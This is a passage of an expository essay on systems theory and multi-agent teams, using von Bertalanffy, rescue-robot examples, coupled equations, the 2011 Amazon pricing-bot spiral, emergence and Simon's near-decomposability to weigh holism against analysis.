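# Systems Theory and Multi-Agent Systems: Understanding the Whole and Setting Goals for the Team

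## What a system is, and three claims about its parts

Systems theory studies things whose parts affect one another, such as an organism with its cells or an economy with its firms. Its best-known thesis is that nobody can understand such a whole by studying the parts one at a time, because the parts act differently in relation to each other. People who build or manage groups of robots, programs or human workers can use this thesis to argue that a goal belongs to the team and not to each member. Whether that argument works depends on exactly what the thesis means, and an example with two robots is enough to show most of the distinctions.

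Two rescue robots are available to search two areas. Area A holds 10 survivors and area B holds 6. Each robot can find everyone in one area but doesn't have time to search both. When an engineer tests the robots separately, each goes to A and finds 10 people, the best score possible for one robot. When the engineer sends them out together, both go to A again, and the team finds only 10 of the 16 survivors. Both robots worked properly and did the same thing as in the test. Nobody could have worked out the team's result from the two test scores alone, which add up to 20, more than the number of survivors in both areas.

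### Systems and their properties

The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, defined a system as a complex of interacting elements, and he was careful to say what he meant by interaction. Take an element in some set of relations, R, and then in a different set, R′. If it behaves differently in the two, there is interaction. If it behaves the same way in both, the elements are independent as far as R and R′ are concerned. (He also wrote the idea out as a set of simultaneous differential equations.)

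Under this definition, whether something is a system depends on which behaviour one measures. If the engineer records only where each robot goes, the robots don't interact, because each goes to A whether or not the other is present. This lack of interaction is what went wrong. If the engineer instead records how many people each robot finds, the pair is a system. A robot alone finds 10 people in A, but two robots there still have only 10 to find between them, so at least one must find fewer than it did alone.

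Von Bertalanffy called a characteristic summative if an element has it in the same way inside and outside the complex, so that adding up the elements' values gives the total. Weight is a simple example. A constitutive characteristic depends on how the elements are related, so understanding it requires knowing the relations as well as the parts. His example was isomers, compounds that contain the same atoms in different arrangements. Ethanol and dimethyl ether each have two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen. Their molecular weights are equal because each is the sum of the same atomic weights, but at room temperature ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas.

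The robots have properties of both sorts. If each weighs 30 kilograms, the pair weighs 60 wherever they are. The number of survivors they find is constitutive: 10 if both go to A, 6 if both go to B, and 16 if they split up. How many the second robot adds depends on where the first one went. Von Bertalanffy made a similar point in general terms, saying that we can think of a sum as built up gradually but must think of a system as composed all at once, because the interrelations belong to it from the start. He found the phrase "the whole is more than the sum of parts" somewhat mystical, and took it to mean simply that the characteristics of isolated parts do not explain constitutive ones.

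### Agents, teams and goals

An agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what it observes. People, rescue robots, trading programs and AI models that can act on their own are all agents. A multi-agent system is a system whose elements are agents. Ten robots in ten sealed rooms are not a multi-agent system, because nothing one robot does affects the others.

A team is a group of agents whose success people judge by one common outcome, here the number of survivors found. Economists have studied teams since the 1950s, and they use the word more narrowly. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) starts from a particularly simple form of organisation, as a first step towards a scientific treatment of organisations in general. *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (Radner, 2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control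 different decisions and may act on different information. Even when the members agree completely about the aim, they still have to work out who should decide what, who should know what, and which decision rules are efficient once those two things are settled. The theory deals with these questions.

The standard team problem assumes perfect agreement. The economist Theodore Groves points out that it therefore raises no difficulty about incentives, but that members of an organisation may well pursue objectives different from its own, particularly when the leaders know too little to monitor them. If a firm judges its sales department by total sales, the department is a team in the broad sense, but it may not be one in Radner's sense because the salespeople may care mostly about their own commissions.

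A team-level goal is a standard of success for what the whole group achieves, such as "find as many of the 16 as you can between you". An individual goal is a standard of success for one agent. "Find as many people as you can" is an individual goal, and the engineer tested the robots on it. "Search area B" is also an individual goal, even if the engineer chose it by considering the team's total. This is easy to miss because "goals for the team" can mean either that someone sets the agents' tasks with the team in mind or that every agent pursues the team's result directly.

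### Where general system theory came from

Von Bertalanffy came to the subject through a dispute in biology. When he began his career in the 1920s, mechanists broke the organism down into cells, molecules and reflexes and, in his view, neglected how these parts come to be organised. Vitalists attributed this organisation to a soul-like factor in the cell or the organism, which he considered an admission of failure. He wanted to study organisation itself by ordinary scientific means. In 1937 he presented the idea of a general system theory in the philosopher Charles Morris's seminar at the University of Chicago, but he left his drafts unpublished because theory had a bad reputation among biologists at the time. A paper announcing the idea reached the proof stage in a German philosophical journal in 1945, but the war destroyed the issue. Further papers followed, and the 1968 book collects work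 from about thirty years.

By then there was also a society, now called the International Society for the Systems Sciences (ISSS). According to ISSS's *History*, von Bertalanffy conceived it in 1954 with the economist Kenneth Boulding, the physiologist Ralph Gerard and the biomathematician Anatol Rapoport, while all four were at a research centre in Palo Alto, and about seventy people met in Berkeley that December to form it. ISSS's *Historical Meetings* lists the Berkeley gathering as an "organizational meeting" and places the founding meeting, as a chapter of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, two years later in New York, which is why both 1954 and 1956 appear as the founding date.

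The society's first aim was to look for concepts, laws and models that have the same form in different fields. Von Bertalanffy's simplest example was exponential growth, which fits bacterial colonies, human populations and the number of publications in genetics, although their causes are unrelated. Critics found this as trivial as discovering that two and two make four for both apples and galaxies. He replied that the problems he had in mind were new and mostly unsolved, especially those in which a large but limited number of elements interact. Such cases have too many elements to trace each chain of cause and effect separately, and too few for random variation to average out. A theory this general is meant to hold whatever the elements are, so people can apply it to robots and AI models, which von Bertalanffy did not have in mind when he worked on metabolism and growth.

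### Three claims

Discussions of wholes and parts tend to run three claims together:

1. Nobody can derive the behaviour of a whole from its parts as studied in isolation.
2. Nobody can understand a part outside the whole to which it belongs.
3. Designers and managers should therefore set goals for the whole.

Each of the three claims needs its own argument. Von Bertalanffy combined two of them in a single sentence when answering Bertrand Russell, who had rejected the idea that one can state the laws for a part only by considering its place in the whole. Von Bertalanffy wrote that one cannot sum up the behaviour of the whole from the isolated parts, and that one has to take the relations between systems into account to understand the parts. But evidence that the behaviour of the whole cannot be derived from the isolated parts is not by itself evidence that the parts cannot be understood on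 their own.

On the derivation of wholes, the robots' solo tests do not determine the team's result, and a second pair of robots proves it. This pair follows a different rule from the original pair: each robot goes to the area with the most survivors among those no other robot is already heading for. Alone, such a robot goes to A and finds 10 survivors, just as each robot in the original pair does. Together, the first to set off goes to A, the other goes to B, and they find all 16. The two pairs have identical solo test records but different team results, so no formula could derive the team results from those records.

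W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), reached a related conclusion by considering how the same parts can be coupled in different ways. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* (Drack and Pouvreau, 2015) quotes him as saying that the behaviour of the whole machine is determinate only once someone specifies the details of the coupling.

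This result is fairly modest, though. Ashby's remark implies that the whole becomes determinate once the details of the coupling are known, and von Bertalanffy granted that someone who knows all the parts and the relations between them may derive the system's behaviour from that of the parts. He called these statements trivial from the standpoint of physics. He also named two conditions for studying parts separately and then combining the results. The interactions must be absent or weak enough to neglect, and the relations must be linear, so that the total obeys an equation of the same form as the parts do. The claim that a whole cannot be derived from its isolated parts is false where both conditions hold, so it needs to be checked case by case.

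The claim about understanding parts is stronger. The original robots can be fully understood on their own, because they always go to A, both in solo tests and in the field. So it is possible to understand each robot alone and still be unable to work out the team's result from their test scores. Other parts do change when they are put together. Von Bertalanffy's physical example was three electrical conductors, each with a charge that can be measured separately. Once wires connect them, the charge on each depends on the whole arrangement.

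But a part that behaves differently around other parts can still be understood apart from them. The robots in the second pair change their behaviour when they meet, and an engineer could discover this in a laboratory without the actual team, by rolling a dummy robot towards A and watching the real one turn to B. Russell gave the example of the eye, which can be understood perfectly well in isolation as a receptor of light, given the stimuli that come in and the nerve impulses that go out. Von Bertalanffy conceded something similar for the beat of a heart and the twitch of a muscle, but denied it for embryonic development, metabolism and growth. If he was right on both counts, whether a part can be understood in isolation varies even within one organism.

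The claim about goals differs in kind because it is about what somebody ought to do. Someone can accept all of von Bertalanffy's views about systems and still resist this claim, as he did himself where the elements are people. He thought that viewing the state as an organism, with citizens as its cells, would provide the foundation for a totalitarian state. For him, the ultimate precept of a theory of organisation was that "the Leviathan of organization must not swallow the individual". His concern was for human beings, who have lives of their own to lose, so his warning does not settle how to instruct a pair of rescue robots. It does show that moving from claims about wholes to a claim about goals requires a further premise about what the goals are for.

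Even with robots, setting a team-level goal does not guarantee the best team result. Suppose the engineer replaces "find as many people as you can" with the team-level goal, but the robots are identical, cannot communicate and must choose at the same moment. The team does best if one robot goes to A and the other to B, but neither robot can determine which site to take. If both must follow the same rule, the best rule sends each robot to A with probability 5/8. They then split up a little under half the time and find 12.25 people on average, which is more than the 10 they found before but well short of the 16 they would find by always splitting up. A way to communicate would let them reach 16, and so might a reward that the engineer calculates separately for each robot. Ordering one robot to search A and the other to search B would also work. Those orders are individual goals, although the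 engineer had to look at the team's total to write them.

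## Why holists say the parts alone do not explain the whole

Von Bertalanffy wrote that scientists had in the past tried to explain what they observed by reducing it to the interplay of elementary units that they could study independently. By the middle of the twentieth century, physicists, biologists and social scientists were all meeting problems of organisation that this method did not solve. He found it striking that they had reached these problems largely unaware of each other's work and often from contradictory philosophies. This is weak evidence for holism, since people in different fields can pick up the same fashion. His better argument is a short mathematical one.

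### Von Bertalanffy's equations

He described a system by a list of quantities, Q₁ to Qₙ, one for each element. They might be the sizes of several animal populations or the concentrations of several chemicals. Each quantity changes at a rate that can depend on all of them:

dQᵢ/dt = fᵢ(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ)

The left side is the rate at which element i changes, and fᵢ is the rule that determines this rate. Von Bertalanffy pointed out that equations of this form leave out where things are in space and their history, but they are enough for his purpose.

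Near a state of rest, if each Q stands for the distance from its resting value, one can usually write the rule as a sum of simple terms. For the first element the sum begins a₁₁Q₁ + a₁₂Q₂ + … + a₁ₙQₙ, and terms with squares and products follow. The coefficient a₁₁ measures how the element affects its own rate of change. The terms that contain the other Qs, called cross terms, measure how the other elements affect it. If all the cross terms are zero, only this remains:

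dQᵢ/dt = aᵢᵢQᵢ + terms in higher powers of Qᵢ

Each element now changes just as it would if the others did not exist, so anyone can study them one at a time and add up the results. Von Bertalanffy called this physical summativity, or independence, and gave a heap of bricks as an example.

Two elements are enough to show what cross terms can do. Let

dQ₁/dt = −Q₁ + cQ₂
dQ₂/dt = −Q₂ + cQ₁

where c measures how strongly each element feeds the other. Alone, either element obeys dQ/dt = −Q whatever c is, and it dies away, losing about 63 per cent of its value in each unit of time. To find out what the pair does, add the two equations and then subtract one from the other. The sum Q₁ + Q₂ changes at −1 + c times its own size, and the difference Q₁ − Q₂ at −1 − c times its own size. A negative rate means decay and a positive rate means growth. With c at 0.5 the rates are −0.5 and −1.5, so the pair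 settles at zero, though more slowly than either element would alone. With c at 2 they are 1 and −3. The difference between the elements vanishes, but their sum grows without limit. If both elements start at 10, they develop as follows:

| c | Rates of the pair | Each element after 1 unit of time | Each element after 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no interaction) | −1 and −1 | 3.7 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 and −1.5 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
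| 1 | 0 and −2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 and −3 | 27 | 1,484 |

An experimenter who isolates the elements will get the same measurements in all four cases, and so cannot tell from them whether the pair will die out or explode. Likewise, the two pairs of rescue robots had identical solo scores but different team results. The equations also show that the error from studying parts alone varies in size. At c = 0.01, the rates are −0.99 and −1.01, so ignoring the interaction would cause very little error. Analysts emphasize cases like this, in which a system is nearly decomposable.

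The equations for the pair are also linear, meaning that they contain no squares or products of the variables, so they meet one of von Bertalanffy's two conditions for studying parts separately. Each part decays exponentially alone, and their sum also changes exponentially, but it can grow instead of decaying. So unless the pair also meets his other condition, weak interaction, we can't predict whether it will grow or decay from how each part behaves alone.

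The direction of the influence matters too. If Q₂ raises Q₁ while Q₁ lowers Q₂ to the same degree, both oscillate as they die down, although neither does so alone. Von Bertalanffy drew a similar lesson from the mathematician Vito Volterra's equations for animal populations. When two species compete for the same resources, the one with the smaller capacity for growth eventually dies out, but when one species eats the other, both populations rise and fall around an average. Competition is thus in a way deadlier than predation, which studying either species alone would not reveal.

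### The 23-million-dollar textbook

In April 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon behaved much like the pair with c at 2. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a member of his biology laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the prices and found that once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

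Both rules make some commercial sense. Eisen presumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy but could rely on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have to get the book from another seller, so it had to charge well above the going price. If each program were tested against a rival whose price stayed at $100, profnath's would set its price at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06, and neither price would change again.

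Together, the two programs multiplied both prices in every round by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so the prices rose by nearly 27 per cent a day and doubled about every three days. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds at this rate bring it to the peak he recorded on 18 April, $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, still 1.270589 times profnath's price. UPI (2011) reported that Eisen thought an Amazon worker had probably noticed the prices and corrected them by hand.

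In the equations, if the two elements influence each other with different positive strengths, a and b, the pair grows without limit whenever a × b is greater than 1. Prices set by the two programs likewise rise without limit if the product of their multipliers is greater than 1. If bordeebook had added 0.1 per cent to profnath's price instead of 27 per cent, the product would have been just under 1 and both prices would have drifted slowly down. So nobody could tell from profnath's program alone whether prices would spiral up or down. The management theorist Russell Ackoff warned more generally that improving the parts separately does not necessarily improve the whole.

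But explaining what happened takes little more than the parts. Anyone who knew the two multipliers, and knew that each program reacted to the other, could have predicted the prices almost to the dollar. Eisen worked this out from the listings, without seeing either program. This is consistent with von Bertalanffy's view, since he granted that the parts together with their relations yield the behaviour of the whole. He thought the point had become confused in biology, psychology and sociology because researchers tended to break phenomena into independent elements and causal chains and overlook the relations between them. An economist who studied each seller's program while holding the rival's price fixed would be making that mistake.

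### Russell's eye and the cost of independence

In a 1948 book quoted by von Bertalanffy, Bertrand Russell wrote that science had progressed through "analysis and artificial isolation", and he used the isolated eye as an example. He therefore thought it prudent to take the mechanistic view as a working hypothesis and to give it up only where there was clear evidence against it. In biology, he added, such evidence was so far "entirely absent".

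Von Bertalanffy called this "profoundly untrue" of the basic processes of life. He said that studying parts in isolation was useful to biologists but in no way sufficient. Some of the best evidence in his book is the biologist Hans Driesch's experiments on sea urchins. If an experimenter divides a sea urchin's egg at an early stage, each half develops into a complete animal, although the undivided egg would have made only one. Two whole eggs fused together also make one normal animal. What half an egg turns into therefore depends on whether the other half is attached. Driesch concluded that a soul-like factor must be steering the process towards its goal. Von Bertalanffy gave a more ordinary explanation, that a system which exchanges matter with its surroundings can reach the same steady state from different starting points.

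This is the kind of evidence Russell said was missing, because a part behaves differently once isolated. It does less to undermine his method, since Driesch made the discovery by dividing eggs and watching what the pieces did. Isolating a part is a good way to find an interaction, as long as the isolated part is then compared with the same part in place.

Von Bertalanffy could also explain why an organ such as the eye is easy to study alone. He argued that the cross terms, which represent interactions between parts, shrink as an organism develops. What a region of an early embryo becomes depends on its position in the whole, but later each region is committed to one organ and develops more or less independently of the rest. He called this change progressive segregation, and he called each part's growing dependence on itself alone progressive mechanization. On this account, an adult eye works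 in isolation because the interactions that shaped it are largely over, but explaining how the eye forms still requires studying the embryo.

As long as the parts of a system interact, the system can respond to a disturbance by settling into a new steady state. It loses this self-regulation once the parts become independent, because each then carries on regardless of the others. Two pairs of rescue robots show the difference. The robots in the flexible pair avoid each other's areas, while those in the other pair have fixed orders, one to go to area A and one to area B. Both pairs find all 16 survivors when everything works. If the robot that would have gone to A breaks down before setting off, the remaining robot in the flexible pair goes to A and finds 10 people, but the one with fixed orders still goes to B and finds 6.

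Von Bertalanffy also saw this trade-off in societies. In what he called a primitive community, nearly everyone can do nearly any job, but in a highly differentiated one, each member has a particular function. In some ant colonies, differences in nutrition turn some individuals into workers and others into soldiers. He thought that progress requires specialisation, but that specialised parts are hard to replace and losing one may bring down the whole system. He called this a "tragical tension" and added that mechanisation in living things is never complete, so organisms keep some ability to regulate themselves.

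It is less clear how far the biological evidence applies to groups of agents. Von Bertalanffy observed that atoms, molecules and crystals generally form when existing elements join together, whereas an organism begins as one whole that divides into parts. A robot team is more like a crystal, because its members and their rules existed before the team did. The embryo shows that some parts owe their character to the whole in which they developed, but this is weak evidence about agents built and tested before they joined a team. Employees are in between, since they join a firm as adults but learn much of their work there.

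### When the only way to find out is to run it

Everything so far is consistent with the view that the parts and their relations together explain the whole. Many holists want to say more, and they usually use the term "emergence". In its weakest sense, emergence means only that the whole has a kind of property that the parts cannot have. The philosopher Mark Bedau gives the example of a circle in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. No single point has a shape, but anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can easily work out that they form a circle.

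Bedau defends a more demanding notion, weak emergence. A property of a whole is weakly emergent if someone with all the facts about the parts and their interactions could derive it, but only by simulating what every part does, step by step. His main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It uses an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at once. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

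Some patterns are easy to predict. A single living cell dies at the next step, and a square of four never changes. But the R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, expands irregularly and scatters debris across the grid. Bedau maintains that the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to let the game run. It settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps.

The example is useful because its parts are so simple. A cell and its eight neighbours have only 512 possible combinations of states, so one can test how a cell responds to every one of them. The relations are equally simple, since each cell responds only to the cells next to it. Yet even someone who knows all this cannot quickly predict what the R pentomino will do. Interaction alone does not cause this difficulty. In a variant that Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive and then never dies.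 Each cell still depends on its neighbours, but it is easy to see that life will spread outwards in a growing square.

Like Spreading Life, the booksellers' prices can be predicted without following each round. The price after 50 rounds is the starting price times 1.2684^50. The pair of equations has a similar shortcut. The prices and the equations are both good examples of von Bertalanffy's point about isolated parts, but neither is weakly emergent.

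It can be hard to establish whether a particular property is weakly emergent. Under Bedau's definition, a property is not weakly emergent if there is a shortcut for deriving it, even one that nobody has noticed. There is a strong argument that no general shortcut exists for the Game of Life as a whole. Conway proved that patterns in it can carry out any computation, and Alan Turing had already proved that no general procedure can tell which computations will come to an end. It follows that no general procedure can predict the eventual fate of every pattern. This doesn't rule out a shortcut for one particular pattern of five cells.

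Bedau also argues that some descriptions of the whole explain things that a record of the parts leaves out. For example, a transit strike might cause a traffic jam that makes everyone in an office late. One could in principle explain this by tracing how each car blocked another, but that account would not show that the same people would have been late even with different cars on the road, because the strike had pushed traffic above a critical density. Bedau says the jam consists only of cars, but his argument gives holists a reason to study traffic density as well as individual drivers.

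### Properties that nobody could derive

A bolder claim is that some properties of a whole could not be derived from its parts even with unlimited computing power. A classic source is *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* by the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925). His definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergentism*, says that the characteristic properties of such a whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of its components in isolation or in other wholes with a different structure. Broad still held that the lower-level features completely determine the emergent ones, but he denied that anyone could work out the result in advance.

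His condition is stricter than von Bertalanffy's because it lets the investigator study the parts in other combinations. An example with three imaginary elements shows what it would take to meet it. Let dQ₁/dt = −Q₁ + Q₂Q₃, and let the other two elements follow the same pattern. If any one of the three is absent, the products are zero for the elements that remain, so every test of a single element or a pair shows only decay. With all three present and starting at 2, each begins to grow at a rate of −2 + 4 = 2 and continues without limit. If nothing similar happens in any other combination of elements, the investigator can discover the product term only by observing these three together.

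But once someone has discovered the term, it goes into the equations like any other, and von Bertalanffy would count it among the relations. So how far his concession conflicts with Broad's claim depends on what "knowing the relations" includes. If it means knowing only how the parts are arranged, Broad could be right that the whole cannot be derived from the parts and their relations. If it also includes knowing the laws that apply to parts so arranged, the whole can be derived, but investigators may have to learn some of those laws by studying the whole itself.

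Bedau calls something strongly emergent if no added equation for the parts could capture it. A strongly emergent whole would have causal powers that no combination of its parts' powers could explain, and those powers would affect the parts. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that if causes among the parts are enough to produce every event among them, there is nothing left for the whole's extra powers to cause. Bedau allows that strong emergence is possible and that consciousness might be a case of it. But he finds no sign of it in current science, and says that nearly all attempts to supply evidence go back to one decades-old explanation of consciousness by the neuroscientist Roger Sperry.

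### Relations that make the parts what they are

Another kind of holism concerns the parts themselves. A relation is internal to a thing if the thing would not be what it is without that relation. For example, a banknote stops being money if the economy that accepts it disappears, even though its paper and ink stay the same. According to the doctrine of internal relations, all of a thing's relations, or at least all the important ones, are internal. Philosophers often associate this doctrine with F. H. Bradley and other British idealists of around 1900.

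Holists argue, roughly, that what a thing is depends on what it can do, which depends on the things around it, so it becomes a different thing if its relations to them change. Holists therefore conclude that a scientist who removes a part from its whole to study it ends up studying something else. Analysts reply that this confuses a thing with the descriptions that apply to it.

Von Bertalanffy's equations do not depend on the doctrine of internal relations and fit rather badly with it. In the example with c, the first element follows the rule dQ₁/dt = −Q₁ + cQ₂ whether or not the second is present. Its behaviour changes when Q₂ changes, but its rule does not, and in that sense the element stays the same. Embryos support the doctrine better, because a region's position in the whole can permanently alter the rule by which it develops. But this is an effect of the region's past, and once the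 region is committed to becoming an eye, a biologist can remove the eye and study how it responds to light.

Holists therefore need none of the more ambitious doctrines to defend the claim that a whole cannot be derived from its isolated parts. The claim holds whenever the parts affect one another too strongly to ignore, as the two pricing programs did. In cases of weak emergence, even someone who knows how all the parts affect one another may have to run the whole system to see what it does. Holists need strong emergence only if they want to deny that the parts and their relations together determine the whole in a way that science can explain. Holists who say that no part can be understood outside its whole need something like internal relations, and von Bertalanffy's remarks about hearts and muscles count against that as a general rule.

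## Why analysts say parts and their relations are enough

Analysts start from von Bertalanffy's concession that the parts and their relations may together be enough to derive the whole. They claim that an investigator can study the parts and the relations piece by piece and then combine the results, as engineers do when they prove something about a system from proofs about its parts. They don't claim that the isolated parts are enough. Some of their arguments concern logic and the meaning of words, while others concern how strongly things in the world happen to affect one another.

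### What "sum" means

People who say that a whole is more than the sum of its parts seldom say what the sum would be. Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science*, thought this caused much of the confusion. He listed eight ways people use the words "whole" and "part". A stretch of land, a period of time, a melody, the process of eating and a force in physics all have parts, but adding up the parts means different things in different cases and sometimes means nothing. Weights add in the ordinary way. Forces add according to direction as well as size, so a pull of 3 units to the north and a pull of 4 to the east act together like a single pull of 5 in a direction between the two. Nobody has defined a useful sum for densities, so the claim that a body's density is the sum of the densities of its parts is neither true nor false.

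Holists often say that a melody is not the sum of its notes. Nagel agreed that this is true if "sum" means the notes in no particular order, but he found it trivial. If holists have no definite meaning of "sum" in mind, there is nothing to compare the melody with. In either case, a musician can analyse the melody into notes that stand in definite relations to one another, and written music does at least part of this.

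Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people perceive patterns as wholes, had a deeper objection. They held that a note gets its character from its place in the melody, so a B leading up to C is very different from a B that serves as the home note. Nagel replied that this objection can't rule out identifying notes separately, because stating it requires doing so. To say that B differs in the two places, a speaker has to pick out the same note in both, and so must be able to identify it apart from either melody. His reply also counts against the stronger forms of the doctrine of internal relations.

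Nagel defined the behaviour of a machine or organism as the sum of the behaviour of its parts, relative to a given theory, if someone can deduce the behaviour of the whole from that theory and a description of how the parts are arranged. One of his examples was specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given quantity of a substance by one degree. Physicists could use the kinetic theory of the nineteenth century, which treats matter as moving molecules, to explain certain relations between the specific heats of gases but not those of solids. Quantum theory let them explain solids too. The thermal properties of a solid are therefore sums relative to quantum theory but not relative to the older theory, although the solid is the same. A holist who points to a property that nobody can yet derive may only have found a gap in current theory.

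Nagel applied this to a favourite example of the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler. Electric charge on an egg-shaped metal conductor spreads over the surface and becomes densest where the surface curves most. An experimenter can't build up this pattern one patch at a time, because each new charge spreads out and changes the density everywhere else. But physicists can deduce the pattern from assumptions about how charged particles behave, so a whole that can't be assembled bit by bit may still be analysable.

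A holist might object that this definition includes the arrangement in what the analyst knows. It would count the 16 survivors found by the second pair of robots as a sum, although von Bertalanffy called this kind of property constitutive. The holist and the analyst agree on the facts here and differ only about what to call them. Agassi observes in *The Whole and Its Parts* that both sides in the traditional debate assume a simple machine such as a clock is the sum of its parts. By Nagel's definition this is true, but only because the theory of mechanics comes with a description of how the wheels fit together.

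Nagel concluded that scientists can certainly analyse some wholes whose parts depend on one another, but that nobody had yet produced a fully satisfactory analysis of others, such as living organisms. He thought no general argument could settle the matter in advance.

### If everything depends on everything else

A more damaging objection to the stronger forms of holism, made by D. C. Phillips in *Holistic Thought in Social Science* (1976), is that they would make inquiry impossible. If nobody can understand a part without understanding the whole it belongs to, and most wholes are themselves parts of something larger, then a biologist would have to understand the animal before the heart, the herd before the animal, the ecosystem before the herd, and whatever contains the ecosystem before that. Nobody could know anything without first knowing everything. Phillips took this argument from William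 James and Bertrand Russell, who had used it against followers of Hegel. Bailis sets it out in detail in *Against and For Holism* before answering it on the holists' behalf.

The same difficulty appears in a whole with only three elements, A, B and C. According to the strict holist, studying A alone is pointless because it leaves out A's relations, and studying A and B together is pointless because C affects them both. That leaves only studying all three together, so the holist's advice for understanding the whole is to understand the whole. Some holists avoid this problem by accepting that studies of single elements and pairs are useful, but Phillips replied that they are then doing what analysts do. He also pointed out that holists had often claimed analysis could never explain such things as electrical fields or genetic inheritance, which it later did.

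Bailis answers by giving up the strongest claim. He accepts that studying something in isolation yields real knowledge, and denies only that this is enough to understand the thing as a part. An investigator can then begin anywhere and revise the results after learning more about the surroundings, which removes the regress. This also brings the two sides much closer, since Phillips conceded that holists had rightly drawn attention to the relations between parts and to the difficulty of predicting what wholes will do.

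Bailis uses a flock of 17 hens with a strict order of dominance to illustrate what studying parts in isolation misses. No hen is eighth in the order when she is alone. To establish that she is eighth, an observer has to see seven hens dominate her and see her dominate the other nine. Working out the whole order requires doing the same for every other hen. Bailis thinks that analysis does not ordinarily supply such information.

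An analyst could try to work out a flock's pecking order from its pairs. Seventeen hens make 136 pairs, and the analyst could put each pair in a pen and record which hen dominates. If each pair behaves the same way in the pen as in the yard, the hens and their pairwise relations are enough to determine the order. If some hens back down only when a third is nearby, the pens will give the wrong order and the analyst will have to observe the hens together in the yard. Whether the parts can be studied in small groups therefore depends on the hens, and both sides could agree to run the experiment.

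Social scientists also disagree about wholes in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* distinguishes two debates. The "dispensability debate" is about whether social scientists could do without explanations in terms of social phenomena such as institutions. The "microfoundations debate" is about whether such explanations need to be backed up by an account of what individuals do. A holist can maintain that we need institution-level explanations without denying that psychologists can study an institution's members separately.

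### Near-decomposability

If Phillips is right, some separate study must be possible, but his argument doesn't explain why. The economist Herbert Simon offered an explanation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). In many systems the elements form groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. He called such systems nearly decomposable. His main example was a building that loses no heat to the outside. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If temperatures start out uneven, they even out within each room in a few hours but take several days to even out between rooms.

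Four rooms are enough to show how this works. Rooms A₁ and A₂ form one pair, and B₁ and B₂ form another. Heat passes easily between the two rooms of a pair, so that each changes by 1 degree per unit of time for every degree of difference between them. It passes a hundred times more slowly between A₁ and B₁, and between A₂ and B₂. With each symbol standing for a room's temperature, the first room obeys

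dA₁/dt = (A₂ − A₁) + 0.01(B₁ − A₁)

and the other three follow the same pattern.

The temperature difference between the two rooms of pair A shrinks at a rate of 2, because the warmer room cools while the cooler one warms. The weak exchange with pair B hardly affects this. Heat that flows within a pair does not change the pair's average temperature, because one room gains what the other loses. Only the weak exchange changes the averages. It moves each average towards the other at 0.01 times the gap between them, so that gap shrinks at a rate of 0.02. Differences within a pair therefore shrink a hundred times faster than differences between pairs.

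If the rooms start at 30, 20, 20 and 10 degrees, their temperatures change as follows:

| Time | A₁ and A₂ | B₁ and B₂ | A₁ and A₂ if pair A were sealed off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 and 20.0 | 20.0 and 10.0 | 30.0 and 20.0 |
| 1 | 25.6 and 24.2 | 15.8 and 14.4 | 25.7 and 24.3 |
| 3 | 24.7 and 24.7 | 15.3 and 15.3 | 25.0 and 25.0 |
| 100 | 20.7 and 20.7 | 19.3 and 19.3 | 25.0 and 25.0 |

Weak interactions can have large effects if they last long enough. An investigator who ignores pair B predicts pair A's temperature almost correctly at first. By time 3, the two rooms in pair A have evened out and the error is only 0.3 degrees. By time 100, the error is more than 4 degrees, because the investigator expects pair A to stay at 25 degrees forever while the whole building is settling at 20.

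But the investigator needs only the average of each pair of rooms to correct the error. If pair A had started at 40 and 10 instead of 30 and 20, its average would still have been 25, so the average of pair B would have followed exactly the same path. This matches Simon's two general results, that in the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and that in the long run the others affect it only through aggregates such as averages.

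This depends on heat passing more easily within the pairs than between them. If it passed equally easily, both gaps would close at a rate of 2, and an investigator could never treat pair A as a separate system.

Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all imaginable systems, but argued that they are common in the real world. The forces inside a molecule are generally stronger than those between molecules, and employees of a firm generally interact more within a department than across departments. The price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others. He made one exception in the economy for consumption, which is strongly linked to most other sectors.

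Herbert Simon argued that the links between people are limited because a person can carry on only one conversation at a time. That reason doesn't apply to programs that can exchange messages with many others at once. A team of AI agents might still be nearly decomposable because of how its designer connected it, but someone would have to check.

### The two watchmakers

Simon also used a parable to explain why complex things so often consist of subsystems. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the work on the unit in his hands.

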